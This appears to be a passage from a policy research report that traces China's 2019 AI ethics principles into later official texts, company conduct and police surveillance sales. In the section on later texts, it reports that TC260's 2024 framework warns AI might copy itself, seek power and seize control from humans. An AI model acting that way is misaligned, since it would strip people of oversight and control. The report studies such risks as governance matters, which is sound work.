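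The long-term sentence in the Governance Principles comes at the end of the principle on agile governance, which is mostly about finding and resolving risks promptly. The committee added anticipation (预判), which matters more for systems that do not yet exist. DigiChina's translation has "increasingly advanced AI" and the official one has "higher level of AI in the future", but the Chinese means AI more advanced than today's, which could be anything from next year's speech recognition to superintelligence. The translations also differ on who should benefit. The Chinese text has "humanity" (人类), DigiChina has "society", and the official version has "human society". Someone who reads only DigiChina's version might miss that the committee meant the whole human species.

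The committee knew the terms AGI and superintelligence, since Zeng was a main author of both its text and the Beijing one. It is unclear why the committee did not use them. Zeng and Li Renhan both comment on AI in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), but neither mentions the choice of words. Zeng says that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social and economic impact of their work. Li was talking about regulation in general when he said that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think", so his remark does not establish why the terms were left out.

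None of the three groups said how capable an AI system must be before its developers should pause work or even disclose it. They did not describe a test for dangerous abilities or assign any organisation to monitor long-term risk. The Governance Principles apply to everyone involved in AI development, so no particular ministry or company has a reason to act first. The AIIA came closest to a test by asking for measurable standards of controllability, but it did not connect those standards to future systems or say what should happen to a product that failed them.

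## What comparisons and later conduct show

### Counting shared words

Yi Zeng studied other organisations' AI principles before he led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 sets, of which 13 came from academic and non-profit bodies, 4 from governments and 10 from companies. A research centre under MOST supported the work.

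The researchers defined ten topics, including privacy, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence, and chose keywords for each by hand. They then expanded the lists with word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They ranked candidate words by closeness to each keyword and cut the list at the first word whose meaning clearly differed from the keyword's. They counted a topic as covered if any word on its final list appeared even once in a set of principles.

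Only one of the 27 sets of principles covered all ten topics. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic bodies did, though four government texts are a very small sample. Most of the sets left out AGI and superintelligence, so Zeng and colleagues recommended "long-term strategic design" for both. Five months later, the Beijing AI Principles included a slightly altered version of that phrase.

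The study can't be used to compare Chinese principles with foreign ones. The only Chinese text in the sample was Zeng's own Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which covered eight of the ten topics. Zeng and colleagues included nothing from Baidu or Tencent, and the three joint texts of 2019 did not yet exist. Their method also measures mentions rather than commitments, so a company that uses the word "safety" once covers the topic as fully as one that describes its tests. Because they worked in English, they could treat safety and security as separate topics, whereas the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

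The project's database later grew to more than a hundred frameworks, with Baidu and Tencent among the contributors. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, used it to argue that different cultures agree on ten themes, including fairness, safety and long-term responsibility. The argument rests on an "interpretive reading" of the project's keywords and gives no counts, so a reader cannot tell how many frameworks mention long-term responsibility or whether the Chinese ones do. Younas also takes the similarities among many frameworks as a sign of dialogue between cultures, though they could also result from drafters copying a standard list.

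*From What to How* (2019) reviews tools for putting AI ethics into practice. It compares the Beijing principles for research and development with European and OECD texts and finds a "remarkable similarity". It also warns of a large gap between principles and practice, partly because people interpret each principle differently.

Danit Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, looked for differences instead. Writing for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, she accepted that all three joint texts largely match international principles, but she thought the Beijing text unusual for its practical goals, its philosophy of symbiosis and its long-term planning. She called Article 10 of the Joint Pledge, on ethical reviews and industry supervision, unique in China and worldwide, because it would bring more oversight than voluntary ethics usually involves, if the Pledge ever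 took effect.

Gal overstates how new the Beijing text's long-term outlook was, since the Asilomar principles had covered superintelligence in 2017. She also praises the text's practical detail, while TechNode said it lacked concrete steps for implementation. They disagree because Gal compared the text with other lists of principles, most of which are vaguer, while TechNode wanted technical instructions that an engineer could follow.

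### What the shared words mean

MERICS found that the Governance Principles broadly resemble the EU's guidelines on privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability, but cautioned that similar terms need not have the same meaning. In its view, for example, the term "human rights" does not commit the Chinese drafters to liberal democratic values. The Chinese wording supports this view. MOST's committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) wrote 人类权益, literally "human rights and interests", rather than 人权, the usual term for human rights, so some of the apparent agreement comes from the translation.

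The other example is "societal security" (社会安全). MERICS takes this to mean stability, with collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, placed ahead of individual freedom. A European official and a Chinese official could both sign a statement that AI should protect society and respect people's rights, but the Chinese official might then cite it to justify installing facial recognition cameras that the European would cite it to remove.

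MERICS is less convincing on "human-machine harmony", which it suspects may be a way of preparing the public for more monitoring. It bases this suspicion on reading the phrase alongside the 2017 plan's call to guide public opinion. Zeng had already given a philosophical account of harmony unrelated to surveillance, although officials could have adopted his phrase for their own reasons.

This kind of ambiguity also appears outside China. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "transparency" can mean explaining a decision so that people can judge its fairness, or tracing a failure so that engineers can make the system safer. Most drafters in their sample chose one meaning or mixed the two.

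### Company procedures and police customers

In 2021 MERICS found that many Chinese technology companies recognised the importance of AI ethics but few had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. Megvii, one of the exceptions, had an AI ethics committee that was supposed to advise the board using internal investigations and whistleblower reports. But one foreign expert Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything. His denial shows that a published list of members is poor evidence of oversight, though it does not prove that the whole committee was a fiction.

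The most serious criticism concerns sales to the police. MERICS links Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk to the development of software for tracking ethnic minorities. It also reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the north-western region of Xinjiang. Several video-surveillance projects across China required this capability. In Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding at least a million Muslims in camps, AI helped the police monitor minorities, although people still decided whom to label a terrorist. Some of these companies had links to the drafting of the principles. A Megvii executive sat on MOST's committee, and Alibaba was a vice-chair of the AIIA.

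An ethics code did not keep the camera maker Uniview out of this business. When an interviewer asked about its Uyghur-tracking software, the company replied that it pursued "tech for social good" through an ethics code and an ethics panel.

According to MERICS, China's leaders see no contradiction here because they rank national security and stability above privacy and individual rights. If that is right, the sales may not have breached the Governance Principles as officials understood them. The problem would then lie partly in the principles, and better procedures would not fix it.

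MERICS adds that the gap between principle and practice is not unique to China, and that other countries also use and export AI for surveillance, but it considers China different in the scale of its ambition to strengthen authoritarian rule with AI. It also says many Chinese scholars sincerely want AI to benefit humanity. TechNode judged that the Beijing drafters had probably written in good faith and had a good track record, but found their principles hard to take seriously given how China was using AI. These points are a stronger defence against the charge of cynicism than against the charge of ineffectiveness, because Zeng could be sincere and still have no say over what Megvii sold to the police. The companies had little freedom either, since the government regulated them, supported them and was often a major customer.

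Some conduct counts in the companies' favour. In 2019 Baidu and ten other companies published a white paper on applying existing car-safety standards to automated driving, and Baidu's security laboratory studied attacks that fool the AI in such vehicles. But Baidu needed safe cars to sell them, so it might have done this work even without ethics principles.

Public anger had a more visible effect. In August 2019 users of ZAO, an app that swaps faces in videos, protested over privacy and copyright. Regulators told the app's parent company to take corrective action, and Tencent's WeChat restricted some access to it. Apparently in response, officials then issued rules requiring online services to label such material.

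Tencent's current list of five principles, *Responsible AI Principles*, omits the ARCC framework. Tencent still treats Tech for Good as the foundation. It now also claims to have a mechanism for identifying and handling risks during development, deployment and operation, including "safety red lines". This is closer to a working procedure than anything in ARCC, but the list does not specify what the red lines forbid. It also omits Jason Si's demand that human beings always be in charge. The nearest equivalent is a belief that AI should always "serve humanity", which does not require that anyone be able to stop a system.

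### Later official texts

Several ideas from 2019 reappear in later official documents. This alone does not show influence, because the State Council and Xi Jinping had asked for controllable AI before any of the joint texts existed. Explicit citations and distinctive phrases repeated word for word are better evidence.

| Later text | 2019 idea that recurs | Binding? | Cites the 2019 texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
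| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | Human control; human-machine harmony | No | Yes, the Governance Principles |
| Science and technology ethics review measures, 2023 | Ethical review | Yes, on a trial basis | Unclear |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Agile governance; human control; risks from advanced AI | No | No |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Ethical review; controllability | Yes, on a trial basis | Unclear |
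| Ethics-Safety Guidelines, May 2026 | Human control; agile governance; opposition to monopolies | No | Not in the official explanation |

The link is clearest for the 2021 norms, which MOST's committee wrote itself. In CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the committee states that the norms implement the Governance Principles "in a detailed manner". It set six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. CSET notes that the committee specified neither a means of enforcement nor any punishment, so the stronger promise of human control came with no stronger means of securing it.

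Ethical review, by contrast, became an obligation. The 2023 measures made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures for AI in particular. These require universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies to set up ethics compliance systems, according to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026). Including companies matters because MERICS had found in 2021 that existing medical ethics committees had no authority over the technology firms that built most healthcare AI.

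Reviewers are to consider human well-being, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). An earlier draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would have required them to confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the party-led social order. One committee would therefore have had to judge both safety and security, the two senses of *anquan*.

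Geopolitechs traces the new review system to a 2022 policy document on the ethics of science and technology, which covers the life sciences as well as AI. Medical research, where ethics committees are long established, is at least as likely a model as the AIIA's Pledge, which had proposed ethical reviews in 2019. The new rules have the same weakness as Megvii's committee, because an institution that reviews its own work has an interest in the result.

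The most explicit official warning about long-term risk came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". MOST's committee had named no specific danger of this kind in 2019.

TC260's framework lists loss of control as an ethical risk, but its remedies are less developed than this warning. Its technical measures for ethical risks consist of checks against discrimination and emergency controls in key sectors. Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 asks developers to run regular safety tests and proposes registration for systems above a certain level of computing power. TC260 described the framework as technical guidance (China Daily, 2024), so developers could disregard it without penalty.

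TC260 did not cite the 2019 texts, but its framework is indirectly linked to them. TC260 wrote that the framework implements the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. The Initiative makes protecting social security and respecting human rights and interests a precondition of AI development (以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提). MOST's committee had used exactly the same Chinese wording in 2019. A match this long is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as the neighbouring phrase about humanity's common well-being is also identical. But the shared wording concerns social order and people's interests, not whether anyone can control advanced AI.

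TC260 issued its Ethics-Safety Guidelines on 19 May 2026. Jiang and Shi's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026) reports that the drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek. The drafters called for human leadership over AI, with ways to control a system and intervene at key stages. TC260's explanation, available in English as SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), lists nine principles, including "agile co-governance" and the rejection of monopolies.

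These guidelines create no new rules and put national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive at Alibaba, told Jiang and Shi's newspaper that his company had set up an ethics committee for large language models at the outset. Given the Megvii case, it would be useful to know who sits on the committee and what, if anything, it has stopped.

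### Zeng, Xue and the safety association

Concern about long-term risk is easier to trace through people than through the wording of the principles. Zeng became founding director of a centre for long-term AI, according to his International Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Governance, and surveyed opinion in China on whether people can and should develop strong AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that in 2023 he warned the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. He now directs a Beijing institute that appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

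Xue Lan, who chaired MOST's committee, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI. According to Younas, the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is largely Western, but the public positions of Zeng and Xue make it hard to call that fear foreign to China. Their positions also suggest that the committee's mild sentence about more advanced AI may not reflect a lack of concern among its members. However, Singer and colleagues say catastrophic risk first featured significantly in Chinese policy in the 2021 norms, not in the 2019 texts.

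In February 2025, at an event beside the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It includes Tsinghua, BAAI and CAICT, all of which contributed to the 2019 texts. Its representatives call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time staff.

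Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, said the association had government support, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. Singer and colleagues suspect that officials backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

A similar difference affects the association's most important proposal. The English version of its launch document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. None of the 2019 texts had included a threshold. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but does not mention thresholds.

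The AIIA's 2019 Pledge apparently had no signatories, but seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a later set of AI safety commitments that the alliance published. Singer and colleagues describe these commitments as a domestic version of the promises that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the Seoul promises are a more likely model for them than the Pledge.
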